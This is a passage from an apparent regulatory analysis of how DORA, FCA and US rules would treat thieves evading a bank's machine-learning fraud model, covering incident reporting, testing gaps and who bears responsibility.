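Suppose thieves spend six weeks making card payments designed to get past a bank's fraud model. They succeed with 750 payments of €400 each and take €300,000. They don't break into the bank, steal a staff password or alter the bank's software. Cardholders complain, and analysts eventually recognise the pattern.

#### Would the bank have to report it?

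To count as an incident under DORA, an event must compromise "the security of the network and information systems" and harm the firm's data or services (as reproduced by Springlex, 2025). On the ordinary reading, the shaped payments do not qualify, because the model and the computers worked as the bank had built them to.

On the other hand, EU law could be read to treat a payment ordered by a thief as an incident, though lawmakers probably did not intend this, since it would make almost every card fraud an incident. The law defines the security of a system as its ability to resist events that compromise, among other things, the authenticity of the data it processes, and such a payment is not authentic. DORA also requires banks to report payment incidents that do not involve ICT, if they harm payment data or payment services.

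If the evasion did count as an incident, it could easily be a major one. An incident that affects a critical service but involves no unauthorised access is major if it meets two of several further criteria, including a duration of more than 24 hours and a cost above €100,000. This fraud meets both of these. The criminal who used a stolen staff login took only €50,000, but his break-in could be major because of the malicious access alone. The bank might therefore have to report the smaller theft within a day but never report the larger one as an incident.

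| Rule | Must the bank report the evasion? |
|---|---|
| DORA | Probably not |
| EU payment-fraud statistics | Yes, but only as part of the bank's totals |
| FCA rules | Yes, if the fraud against the bank is significant |
| US 36-hour rule | Not unless it seriously disrupts the bank's business |
| US suspicious activity reports | Yes, as a suspected crime |

The FCA's rules work better here because fraud triggers them, however the thieves committed it. British firms must also tell the FCA anything it would reasonably expect to know. Fraud statistics and crime reports record that money is missing, but they need not record that the thieves had learned to evade a model. Other banks using similar software might therefore get no warning unless the defrauded bank sends one voluntarily, through its supervisor or a group that shares information about threats.

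#### Would a required test have found the weakness?

A threat-led test could have found it but probably would not have. Testers choose methods that real attackers use, and there is little public evidence of criminals systematically probing fraud models. The testers would more likely try to reach the payment system with a stolen login. Even if they did attack the model, the bank retrains it every few months, so a test every three years would leave most versions untested.

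Routine monitoring of the model would find the fraud only after customers complained, and might miss it even then. In the earlier example of a bank with a million payments a day, the model misses 200 frauds daily. The thieves add about 18, a 9% rise that could look like ordinary variation. Analysts would be more likely to find the fraud if they compared the missed frauds with one another, since many would share the same shops and amounts.

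The test that would have helped is an evasion attack on the current model that changes only the fields a thief controls. None of these rules specifically requires that test for fraud detection. From December 2027, the AI Act will in effect require a similar test for new models that score people's credit.

#### Who would be responsible?

EU payment law generally requires the bank to refund the cardholders, unless they were grossly negligent or took part in the fraud. The bank may recover some of the money from merchants under the card networks' rules. If the bank bought the model from a supplier, it can claim against the supplier only if their contract allows it. Under the American guidance, banks should validate and monitor bought models too, even when the supplier keeps the code secret.

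DORA gives a bank's board ultimate responsibility for ICT risk. If evading a fraud model is not an ICT incident, it is less clear that this responsibility applies. In Britain, the senior manager for model risk would have to explain why nobody had tested the model against a thief who adapts to it, though the head of fraud probably chose its decision threshold and the head of security ran the attack tests. A bank can settle who is responsible in advance by naming one person to decide whether a run of missed frauds is an attack, with the authority to order a test, tighten the threshold and warn the supervisor.
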